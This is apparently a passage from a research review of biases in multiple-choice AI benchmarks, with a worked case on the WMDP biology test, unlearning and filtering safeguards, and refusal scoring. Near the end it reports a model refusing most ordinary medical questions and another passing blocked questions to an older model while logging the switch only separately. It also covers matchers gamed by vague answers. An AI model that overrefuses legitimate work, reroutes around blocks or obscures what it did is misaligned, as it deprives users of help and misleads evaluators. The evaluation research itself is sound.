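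Each option stands beside each letter once, so the model's beliefs about the options add the same amount to every letter. They drop out when the evaluator rescales the results to add up to 1, which leaves only the preference. The evaluator averages the preferences over the sample, asks each remaining question once, and divides:

belief(option) ∝ observed(letter) ÷ preference(letter)

Suppose the sample gives a preference of 40% for A and 20% for each other letter. On a new question, the model gives A 42%, B 36%, C 12% and D 10%. Dividing each probability by the preference for that letter gives 1.05, 1.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so the answer changes from A to B, which has about 46% after the values are rescaled to sum to 100%.

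With a 5% sample and four options, PriDe takes an average of 1.15 requests per question, and it doesn't need the answer key. Zheng and colleagues found that it reduced bias more than using the same small number of requests to rotate the options in part of the test. PriDe mostly changed answers that the model had been unsure about. Preferences estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different.

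PriDe needs the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters, which many commercial models don't provide. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers approximated them by sampling 100 answers, which is far more expensive than simple rotation. The method probably also helps little with models that reason first, because their reasoning has usually determined the answer before they write the letter.

A correction can balance how often a model picks each letter without making its answers stable. Ok and colleagues proved that the overall imbalance is the flip rate multiplied by the imbalance among the questions that flip, and a correction might reduce only the second factor. Evaluators should therefore measure the flip rate again after applying a correction. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) warns against relying on ineffective debiasing methods as "safety guarantees". Asking a model to be fair doesn't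 help much either. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias, its imbalance on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1.

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, send a model many prompts without meaningful content, record which answer positions it picks, and then put the correct answers mostly in the positions it picks least. They also tend to place the most similar wrong option far from the correct one.

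This can overcorrect. The model in the earlier example knows half the answers and guesses A 60% of the time on the rest. If each position's share of correct answers is inversely proportional to the model's preference for that position, its guesses are right 16.6% of the time instead of 25%, and its score falls from 62.5% to 58.3%, although it knows as much as before. A balanced answer key avoids this problem.

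One of Jeong and colleagues' preliminary results also looks wrong. Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.6% on MMLU. Hiding the labels or shuffling the options lowered its score by at most 3 points, but doing both lowered it to 23.8%. They infer that the model could no longer use shortcuts. A fall to chance level more likely means that the grading misidentified which option the model had chosen.

### Identical labels and full-text answers

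Removing the option letters and comparing the probabilities of the options' texts reduces letter bias but usually lowers accuracy. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, reports losses of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA.

Nowak and colleagues match the model's written answer to the options instead of comparing probabilities. They put an identical dash before each option, let the model reason, and ask it to write out its chosen option in full. A program extracts the final answer, and a small embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into nearby lists of numbers, finds the nearest option. The method takes one request per question and about 3% more computing time.

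It also works with models that return only text, although *GYROval* calls reordering the only viable remedy for those. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) had already found evidence in favor of reading the text. When a model's written answer and its first-letter probabilities disagreed, the written answer was less sensitive to changes in the question.

Nowak and colleagues measured how much each model's accuracy varied when they moved the correct answers, first with letters marking the options and then with dashes. A ratio of dash variation to letter variation below 1 means that dashes made the scores more stable.

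| Benchmark | Variance with dashes ÷ variance with letters | Models that became more stable |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.11 | 12 of 13 |
| INCLUDE (four languages) | 0.23 | 11 of 13 |
| ARC | 0.33 | 11 of 13 |
| GPQA | 0.49 | 9 of 13 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.99 | 7 of 13 |

Variance falls threefold overall (a ratio of 0.33), but the standard deviation, which measures the typical swing in percentage points, falls by a factor of only about 1.7. On MMLU-Pro, the average shows no gain, and variance would have risen by 29% without one model that improved greatly.

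The overall figure probably exaggerates the benefit for ordinary tests. On every benchmark except GPQA, the researchers also moved the correct answers in the solved examples, which gave the models a perfect pattern to copy when the options had letters. GPQA's ratio of 0.49 was measured under conditions closer to normal. Dashes don't remove position bias, because the options still appear in a list. Some models still scored around 50% on the nonsense questions. The embedding model might also confuse options that differ by a single word, such as "increases" and "decreases".

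### Showing the options last

An evaluator can make answer options less useful as hints by showing them only after the model has finished reasoning. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* found that scores from this format are a good guide to how well models answer without options.

Having the model reason before it sees the answer options adds a second step to each question, and it only works if the question makes sense without the options. The evaluator also has to keep the model from reasoning again once it sees them, which may be difficult with commercial reasoning models. The model can still guess correctly, or pick the option nearest to its own answer when that answer isn't listed.

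Removing the answer options can raise scores as well as lower them. On the theory-of-mind tasks in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, it helped reasoning models but lowered Qwen3-8B's score without reasoning from 55.7% to 51.0%. A fixed adjustment to scores therefore couldn't correct for the effect of the options.

### Harder versions of old tests

Other methods change the questions so that models score lower. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) removes one option at random from each question and adds "None of the above" at the end. If the removed option was correct, "None of the above" becomes the correct answer, and a model then can't earn the point just by picking the least implausible option. The method requires no new distractors or extra requests.

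Removing the best option from a question that asks for the best answer breaks the question, because the second-best option becomes correct. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find these questions, which make up about 20% of MMLU, and left the ones it flagged unchanged. It caught about 99% of them.

When "None of the above" replaced one of the answer options, eighteen open models lost an average of 12.2 points across six benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74.7% to 54.9% and Llama 3.1 70B from 76.8% to 67.0%, so the gap between them grew from 2 points to 12. Elhady and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning cope better, which may be true, but a model would also do badly if it avoided "None of the above". A model that scored 75% on a four-option test would lose up to 19 points if it never chose the new option. Students sometimes avoid this option too, even when it is correct.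 An evaluator can separate the two explanations by comparing accuracy on questions where "None of the above" is correct with accuracy on the rest.

*Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (Ivanov and Volkov, 2025) puts two questions in one prompt and asks for both answers. On WMDP's biology questions, pairing barely affected Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large, but GPT-4o mini lost 23% or 32% of its score (the paper gives both figures). Fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on paired questions from WMDP's chemistry section shrank their losses on three tests by 25% to 40%, so at least part of the loss came from the unfamiliar format rather than missing knowledge.

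They also added names of cities as wrong options to the biology questions. With ten options instead of four, five models lost 9% to 13% of their original scores, and with 26 options they lost 11% to 17%. Anyone who understands the questions can reject the cities, so the extra options made the test harder without usefully limiting guessing or requiring more knowledge of biology.

Ivanov and Volkov combined extra options with question pairing in a new version of MMLU. Large models' scores on it were within about 5 points of their scores on MMLU-Pro, whose harder questions required work by subject experts. Similar scores don't mean the two tests measure the same thing. Harder formats can help separate models that all score near 100% on the original, but they don't give a better estimate of knowledge. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a harder format could make a model look safer than it is.

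### Scoring the effect of the question

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, change the scoring and leave the questions alone. Their score, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, measures how much the question raises the probability of an option. They call it Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ):

NPSQ(*x*) = [ ln P(*x* | *Q*, *C*) − ln P(*x* | *C*) ] ÷ [ −ln P(*x* | *C*) ]

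Here *x* is an option, *Q* is the question and *C* is the part of the prompt that shows the options, which is empty in cloze scoring. The numerator resembles the cloze adjustment that compares an option's probability with and without the question. An option that was already likely without the question can't rise much, so NPSQ divides the change in probability by the largest possible rise. NPSQ is 0 if the question doesn't change the option's probability and 1 if it makes the option certain. The option with the highest NPSQ is taken as the model's answer.

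In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, a man takes a loaf of bread out of the oven, and the model has to choose what happens next. The right ending is that he slices it and serves it warm. The researchers replace a wrong ending with "Hello, everyone." Suppose the context raises the log-probability of the right ending from −30 to −18 and lowers that of the greeting from −8 to −9. Ordinary cloze scoring picks the greeting, because −9 is higher than −18. NPSQ divides each change by the size of the log-probability without the context, so the right ending scores 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4, the greeting scores −1 ÷ 8 = −0.125, and the right ending is picked.

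When Cho and colleagues put the greeting among the HellaSwag answer options, Llama 3.1 8B chose it 93% of the time under ordinary cloze scoring, and accuracy fell by 54 points. Under NPSQ, the model chose it less than 0.2% of the time. NPSQ protects less well when the prompt lists lettered options. On MMLU, the model chose an option telling it to ignore the others 27% of the time under ordinary scoring and 10% under NPSQ.

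NPSQ needs token probabilities and a second pass without the question, which roughly doubles the number of evaluations. It also fails to credit some knowledge. Cho and colleagues estimate that the options influenced models' choices more than the question did in 20% to 60% of cases. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with lettered options, about 60% of such choices were correct. Some of these correct choices may come from shortcuts and others from real knowledge, and NPSQ removes credit for both. The experiments show that NPSQ resists irrelevant options, but testing whether it measures understanding would require comparing it with answers that models write themselves.

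### Answer matching

In answer matching, a second model (the matcher) compares a free-form answer with a reference answer, so it doesn't have to solve the question itself. Chandak and colleagues use the correct multiple-choice option as the reference and also show the matcher the question. They instruct it to check that the answer includes everything in the reference, but to allow answers that are more specific and numbers within 1% of the reference value.

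To check the method, they had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can verify. They measured agreement with that program by Scott's pi:

π = (*P*o − *P*e) ÷ (1 − *P*e)

*P*o is the share of questions on which the two graders agree. *P*e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the graders mark answers correct. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance.

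| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model labels each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

When about half the answers are correct, a value of 0.97 means agreement on roughly 98.5% of all answers. The matcher that reached this value has only 1.7 billion parameters. Average scores aren't enough to judge a method, because the true-or-false method put Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but often gave credit for different questions.

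The comparison somewhat favors answer matching. The matcher graded the same written answers as the rule-based program, whereas the multiple-choice formats required new attempts, and a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. This random variation can't explain the whole difference, because on its own it would produce about as many disagreements in each direction. In 85% of the disagreements with multiple choice, the model was right only when it had options.

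Programs can't check answers in most subjects, so two of the researchers graded responses from four models by hand, 800 on MMLU-Pro and 792 on GPQA-Diamond. For the comparison, they kept only the questions suited to free answers, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On both tests, even the small Qwen3-4B, used as a matcher, agreed with a human grader almost as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers were within the range of human agreement. Multiple choice and judges without a reference answer did clearly worse. When DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini served as judges, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted.

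These results support the matching but don't show whether the reference answers are correct. The human graders also relied on those answers, since many questions needed expertise they didn't have. If a reference answer was wrong, the graders and the matcher would have made the same mistake.

Evaluating 17 models by answer matching cost no more than evaluating them by multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when they saw options. They often worked out an answer, didn't find it in the list, and started again. The models' rankings were almost the same with each of three matchers.

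The main drawback is the loss of questions. Removing those that depended on their answer options cut the dataset by more than half, and law, psychology and history lost a large share of theirs. The remaining questions are a different test, so a fair comparison has to use the same subset with and without the options. If a question has several correct answers, the reference must list all of them, or the matcher will reject correct responses. Tasks such as translation and summarization need another kind of grading.

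Matcher errors matter most when a model knows little. If the matcher accepts a share *s* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy *a* gets

measured accuracy = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

If a grader marks 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong answers as correct, a true accuracy of 60% is measured as 59%, but a true accuracy of 10% is measured as 14%. An evaluator who grades a random sample by hand can estimate both shares and correct the score.

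A model might also learn to exploit the matcher, for example by listing several possible answers. Chandak and colleagues instructed their matcher to allow "additional possible correct answers" and not to judge correctness, so such a list could pass, though they didn't test this. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) examines whether vague, contradictory or wordy responses can fool matchers. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice results as well, because a model that does well only with a matcher is suspect.

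### Matching the remedy to the bias

An evaluator can combine some remedies, for example by using answer matching for questions that make sense without options and rotating the options in the rest. The table covers biases in questions, models, reporting and graders.

| Bias | Diagnostic | Remedy | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for a position or letter | Move the correct answer and measure the flip rate | Balanced answer key, rotation averaging or PriDe | Extra requests; PriDe needs probabilities |
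| Copying the pattern of solved examples | Nonsense questions with patterned examples | Identical labels with full-text answers | Position bias remains |
| Length or wording cues | Count how often the longest option is correct | Rewrite the options and check them again | Repairs can add new flaws |
| Options that reveal the answer | Choices-only accuracy of a strong model | Answer matching, or showing the options last | Many questions need their options |
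| Contamination | New questions of equal difficulty with new answers | Private or regularly replaced questions | Outsiders can't check private questions |
| Wrong answer keys | Expert review of a random sample | Correct the key and publish the error rate | Expert time |
| Filtering against certain models | Compare filtered and unfiltered questions | Also publish scores on an unfiltered sample | Easy questions remain in that sample |
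| Best of many runs | Test the chosen version again | Report only the new run and the number of versions | Developers must cooperate |
| Unpublished results | Compare the results with a list of planned tests | Publish the list first, then every result | Developers must cooperate |
| Judge's preference for an order | Swap the answers | Judge both orders | Twice as many requests |
| Judge's preference for length or its own family | Change the length; compare judges from several families | Correct for length; combine several judges | Useful detail may lose credit |
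| Grader that accepts confident wrong answers | Expert check of answered questions only | Reference answers or a detailed rubric | Expert time |

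## A worked case: the WMDP biology test

The biology part of WMDP, the public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to mass-harm weapons, has a strong length cue and options that reveal many of the answers. Researchers have measured these faults, built two versions of the test that reduce them, and tested the same models on all three versions. The results matter because researchers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model often judge success by how far its WMDP score falls.

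### How its creators wrote and screened the questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 3,668 four-option questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. There are 1,273 questions about biology, 1,987 about cyberattacks and 408 about chemistry. The team included the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and many universities. AI developers' own tests of dangerous abilities were private and covered only a few routes to harm, so outside researchers couldn't use them to develop safeguards.

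Academics and technical consultants drew up threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and then wrote questions about knowledge that would help with those steps. The biology questions cover six topics, including virology, the history of bioweapons and the viral vectors used in gene therapy. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

A public test of dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge, so WMDP is a proxy. Its questions cover facts that someone would learn before the dangerous ones, facts closely related to them, or single components of them. Experts flagged questions that seemed sensitive, two more checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the set under US export rules. The team kept 122 biology questions private. The first release was larger, with 4,157 questions according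 to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, so the earliest published scores don't come from exactly the same test.

Li, Pan and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous. Clues in the answer options complicate both readings because they can raise the score of a model that knows little and make it hard to tell what score a model should get after the knowledge is removed.

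### Using the score to judge unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues developed an unlearning method called RMU alongside the test. RMU trains the model further on biology papers and Wikipedia text. On the biology papers, it pushes the model's internal values in one layer towards a fixed random direction, which makes them hard for later layers to use. On the Wikipedia text, it keeps the values close to those of the original model.

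A successful method should lower the WMDP score and leave the MMLU score almost unchanged. These are the results for three open models:

| Model | WMDP biology, before | WMDP biology, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

After treatment with three older methods, Zephyr-7B answered 44% to 60% of the biology questions correctly, and its MMLU score fell by 7 to 17 points. RMU did much better, but accuracy on MMLU's virology section fell sharply, a drop that isn't visible in the MMLU average. RMU had therefore also removed introductory virology that the researchers wanted to keep.

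Researchers still use this pair of scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a new unlearning method with RMU by accuracy on WMDP's biology and cyber questions, where lower is better, and on MMLU, where higher is better.

To check whether the public questions are a good proxy, Li, Pan and colleagues ran Zephyr-7B on the 122 private ones. Its scores on the two sets were close to each other both before and after unlearning. This is useful evidence, but the same project produced both sets, so the scores may match because the questions share the same clues. With 122 questions, random error is about 9 points either way.

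The biology papers that RMU trains on include those the question writers had used. A large drop in the WMDP score therefore shows that the method works on the literature behind the test, but it is weaker evidence that the method works on dangerous knowledge from other papers.

### How much of the test a model can guess

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in the biology questions before using them to test their own safeguard. The team came from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They found that always choosing the longest option, which doesn't require reading the options, scores 46%, or 28% after correction for chance. The 46% score is about 586 correct answers, compared with 318 for blind guessing.

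They then gave three open models the options without the questions.

| Model | Choices-only accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.67% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.38% | 35% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 50.12% | 33% |

These scores are only 4 to 9 points above the score from always picking the longest option, so a score of 50% on this test is weak evidence of what a model knows. The results don't show that the models used length, since they could also have recognized a true statement or worked out the missing question.

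All three models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. This would have happened on about 20 questions if each model had guessed blindly, and on about 179 if the models had kept their actual accuracies but their successes had been independent of one another. The models largely succeeded on the same questions, so most of the 405 probably contain something that many models can exploit.

Contamination could in principle explain this success, so O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 70B, whose reported training cutoff of December 2023 is three months before WMDP's release. It scored highest of the three. If the reported cutoff is right, this is good evidence that models don't need leaked questions to do well. Llama could still have been trained on the scientific papers behind the questions, but that would count as knowledge of biology, not a leak of the test.

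O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and called the remaining 868 "robust", but the published figures imply that some clues remain. Llama 3.3 70B answered about 696 questions correctly without seeing the questions. Subtracting the 405 leaves 291 correct answers among the other 868, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2 32B. Stronger models could probably exploit more clues, since Ovcharov found that newer models beat a filter based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

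### The same models on the reduced test

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering, a safeguard that deletes text about risky biology before a model is trained. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered data. For another, a filter removed every document in the main training phase that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. This removed 8.4% of the documents. In the shorter final phase, a small classifier checked the documents with listed terms and kept those that looked harmless, so the filter removed only 5.0%. The researchers call this the weak filter.

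| Questions | Unfiltered model | Weak filter | Unfiltered, chance-corrected | Weak filter, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 41.16% | 37% | 22% |
| The 405 removed questions | 73.33% | 56.79% | 64% | 42% |
| The 868 remaining questions | 43.20% | 33.87% | 24% | 12% |

The unfiltered model's score falls by 9.6 points when the test shrinks to 868 questions, and its chance-corrected score falls by about a third, from 37% to 24%. The overall scores in the table match the scores implied by their parts. A third model, with a stronger filter, has a published overall score of 39.91%, but its parts imply 39.28%.

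O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the full biology test, then used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments. Someone who always picked the longest option would score 46%, so 50% was a low bar for showing that the model had learned the material, although this doesn't mean the model was guessing that way.

### Whether 43% is the true score

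At least part of the models' success on the removed questions must have come from knowledge of biology, either because they knew the answers or because it helped them to guess. The filtered model's accuracy was 16.5 points lower than the unfiltered model's on those questions, and only 9.3 points lower on the remaining ones. Deleting biology papers shouldn't make a model worse at noticing which option is longest, so filtering should have had almost no effect on the removed questions if the models had answered them from such cues alone. This is evidence against concluding that the full test overstates the unfiltered model's knowledge by 9.6 points and that the reduced test gives the true figure.

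Removing the questions that three models can answer from the options alone also makes the test harder. The correct option in such a question often states a well-known fact, so a model would tend to get the question right in any format. O'Brien and colleagues removed these easy questions along with the badly written ones. Humanity's Last Exam has the same effect, because its writers kept the questions that certain models failed.

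Two extreme assumptions give a rough range for the share of the full test that the unfiltered model can answer from knowledge. If the 405 removed questions were simply easier and their clues didn't help, the share is 37%. If they were exactly as hard as the rest, the model would have scored 43.20% on them without clues, so about 120 of its 297 correct answers there came from clues, and the share is 24%. Clues in the 868 remaining questions could make the share lower still.

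One set of assumptions in between reproduces both models' scores. Suppose the unfiltered model knows 55% of the answers to the removed questions and 24% of the others, and filtering takes away about half of that knowledge in each group. When a model doesn't know the answer, it guesses correctly 41% of the time on the removed questions and 25% on the others. The unfiltered model would then know 34% of the full test and score about 50.5% with blind guessing, so the clues would have added only about 2 points to its 52.79%. If filtering also removed biology that helped the model guess, the clues added more. If easy facts survived the filter better because more documents mention them, the clues added less. We can't tell from the available scores which of these assumptions is right.

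Reading the models' guesses at the hidden questions would help more than further arithmetic. BenchMarker, the toolkit from Balepur and colleagues, flags a question only if models choose the correct answer without seeing the question and fail to infer what it was. This rule would restore those of the 405 questions that the models had solved by reconstructing the question. It could still flag questions that a model answered from knowledge, because a model can recall a relevant fact without guessing the exact question.

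### Checking for lack of practice

The filter could also have lowered scores by reducing the model's practice with multiple choice, regardless of its knowledge of biology. Training data contains exam questions, including some about biology, and the filter may have deleted enough of these to have this effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that such practice explained most of the difference between older and newer models on several tests.

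O'Brien and colleagues used the same remedy and gave every model the same practice. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 additional multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, after removing any that the biology filter caught.

| Model | Reduced test, before | Reduced test, after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.55% | 45.62% |
| Weak filter | 33.87% | 35.83% |

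The paper gives the unfiltered model's starting score as 43.55% here and 43.20% elsewhere, a difference of three questions. Both models gained about 2 points with practice, so the gap stayed at nearly 10. If lack of practice had caused the gap, the filtered model should have caught up. This is the best evidence in the paper that filtering reduced what the model knew about biology and not just its skill with the format. It doesn't show how much the filtered model still knew, because practice can't teach a model to ignore clues in the answer options and may teach it to use them.

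### The cloze version

O'Brien and colleagues also made a cloze version of the test, which shows the model one option at a time and scores each option by the average log-probability of its tokens. They used OpenAI's o3 to identify 197 questions that only make sense with the options shown together, such as those with "all of the above", and kept the other 1,076. The cloze version includes any of the 405 guessable questions that fit the format, because the model can't compare the options to pick the odd one out.

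The researchers ran other open models on all three versions. These are some of the results:

| Model | Full test | Reduced test | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 64.63% | 46.28% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| Unfiltered 6.9B model | 52.79% | 43.20% | 36.34% |

Moving from the full to the reduced test lowers every score in the table by 8 to 10 points and leaves the order unchanged. For comparing these models, it makes little difference which of the two an evaluator uses. The cloze version does change the picture. Tulu-3 overtakes Llama, and Gemma-3 4B loses its entire 8-point lead over the unfiltered model. (The gap of 0.2 points between those two in the other direction is far too small to mean anything.)

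A cloze score of 36% becomes 15% after correction for chance, less than half the model's corrected score on the full test. Much of that difference may come from the scoring method. In Chandak and colleagues' mathematics experiment, cloze results barely agreed with whether the model could produce the right answer, and Gu and colleagues found that cloze scoring missed a clear difference between two Llama models. A correct option may also score low because the model assigns more probability to a different wording of the same fact. Cloze scoring may not remove the length cue either. The later words of a phrase are often easy to predict, so averaging over tokens can favor long options.

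The cloze version is therefore better for comparing models that had the same kind of training than for estimating how much each one knows. It is risky to declare a model safe based on a test of dangerous knowledge that misses some of what the model knows.

### How the format changes the verdict on a safeguard

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, an extra round of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. In the version of their paper that appeared at ICLR in 2026, they report that both methods lowered biology scores and had only minor effects on general ability. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more on the reduced multiple-choice test, while filtering lowered them slightly more on the cloze version, bringing them close to 25%.

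A researcher who used only one format would have named that format's winner as the better safeguard. The choice of format also changes how large the remaining problem looks. A filtered model still scores 9 points above chance on the multiple-choice version, but on the cloze version it appears to know none of the tested material.

The clues in the options may explain part of this. Filtering removes facts but leaves a model able to read and compare biology text, so the model can still eliminate options or spot the one that looks right. Circuit breaking interferes with the model's ability to read that text. Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports this distinction. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models did well when they could see the abstract that contained the answer, but filtered models that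 had also undergone circuit breaking did not.

Because of WMDP's length cue, the researchers told Claude to avoid making the correct option the longest. Such an instruction can create the opposite cue. If Claude always obeyed, a test-taker could reject the longest option and guess among the other three, which would score 33%.

The filtered model's 33.87% on the reduced test is also almost the same as the 33.5% that Llama 3.3 70B got without seeing the questions. The filtered model is a tenth the size and probably worse at guessing, so some of its score may reflect remaining knowledge. But clues in the options could account for much of it, so a score above 25% doesn't prove that the filter left dangerous facts behind.

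After unlearning, a model that had lost the target knowledge but kept its other abilities could still score 46% on the full biology test by picking the longest option, though many researchers treat 25% as the score of such a model. RMU brought Zephyr-7B down to 31.2%, so the model had apparently lost the ability to use that cue as well. This fits the way RMU works, since it disrupts the processing of biology text, and it fits the damage to MMLU's virology section. A method that removed only the intended facts might leave a higher WMDP score than RMU does, and so be judged less effective.

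The clues matter most for the models in these experiments, because such models have the most answers left to guess. Suppose that a model picks the longest option whenever it doesn't know the answer, and that this works 46% of the time:

| Share of answers the model knows | Score with blind guessing | Score with the longest option |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.5% | 51.4% |
| 40% | 55.0% | 67.6% |
| 85% | 88.8% | 91.9% |

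The clues distort scores most in unlearning research. The length cue adds about 3 points for a leading model that knows most of the material, but it could add 19 for a model after unlearning. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes WMDP as largely saturated, meaning that the best models score near the top, and suggests that its creators designed it more for unlearning research than for measuring practical laboratory knowledge.

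Researchers could replace the 25% target with one measured on the model itself. After applying a safeguard, they could run the full test twice, once with the questions and once with only the options, keeping the options in the same orders. If the model scores 41% both times, seeing the questions doesn't help it, and the 16 points above chance come from the options. If it scores 41% with the questions and 28% without them, it still knows some of the answers or can work them out. Neither result would show how well the model could answer the same questions without options, so researchers would also need to have it write its own answers and grade them against reference answers. The written answers would also help detect a safeguard that has only broken the model's handling of multiple choice.

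## Influences that hide dangerous ability

Most of the errors discussed so far can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Others lower its score, and these may matter more in dangerous domains, because a developer can't always undo a release.

### Refusals scored as wrong answers

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and some add filters that block whole topics. The questions in a test of dangerous knowledge resemble such requests, so models often refuse them. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the questions and gets 80% of the others right. Its score depends on what the evaluator does with the refusals:

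| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 0.7 × 0.8 | 56% |
| Leave them out | 0.8 | 80% |
| Count them as correct | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 | 86% |

*JMed48k* (2026), a Japanese medical licensing benchmark, counts refusals as wrong because a licensing exam measures correct answers. This scoring suits customers, who get nothing from a refusal, but not safety researchers, because an attacker may find a way around the refusal and get the answer.

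Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with two older Claude models and GPT-5 on ordinary medical tests. The other three refused at most 0.4% of the questions in these:

| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals left out | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
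| PubMedQA | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA, text only | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 54.6% |

On the first two tests, Fable 5 moves from last place to first, although its lead on MedQA is within random error.

Leaving refusals out is fair only if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest. On MedQA, Fable 5 refused 222 questions and got 36 wrong. Of these 258 questions, 215 were answered correctly by every other model, and at least 179 of those 215 were questions Fable 5 refused. Most of the refused questions were therefore easy, and Fable 5 would probably score close to 96.6%, its score with refusals left out, if it answered everything.

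On RareBench, a test of rare disease diagnosis, no way of scoring refusals gives a useful measure of Fable 5's ability. The model refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, and its first diagnosis was right in four. Its score is 0.36% if refusals count as wrong and 67% if only the six usable answers count. Rewording the prompt produced 104 more answers, of which 39% were right, while the other models scored 21% to 28% on the whole test. Okonkwo and colleagues warn against comparing these figures, because Fable 5's refusals determined which cases it was scored on.

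A blocked question can also go to a different model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, independent testers found that Fable 5 passed some science questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8 mid-task and recorded the switch only in a separate log. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no such switch in any of their 1,945 refusals. A tester who overlooks the log could report the older model's ability as the newer one's.

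### How developers handle refusals

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports ordinary scores for four biology tests alongside adjusted scores that count refusals as successes. The thresholds come from the scores of human experts.

| Test | Ordinary score | Adjusted score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
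| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes the verdict only on the tacit knowledge test, which has 60 questions. The percentages imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Leaving the refusals out gives 86%, which is also above the threshold. To reach 80% on the whole test, the model would have to be able to answer at least 10 of the 16 questions it refused. That seems likely, given its accuracy on the others, unless it refused the hardest ones.

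Counting refusals as successes avoids underestimating a model, but training the model to refuse more can then raise its score. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

A more direct approach is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for several biology tests because of "refusal-based underperformance". Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic believes the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

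A helpful-only version may also be slightly better or worse than the released model for other reasons. The helpful-only version of Astra did better than the ordinary version on two of three OpenAI tests of biological design, but scored lower on the third, 0.35 against 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score for that test, which is sensible when the aim is to find out what the model can do.

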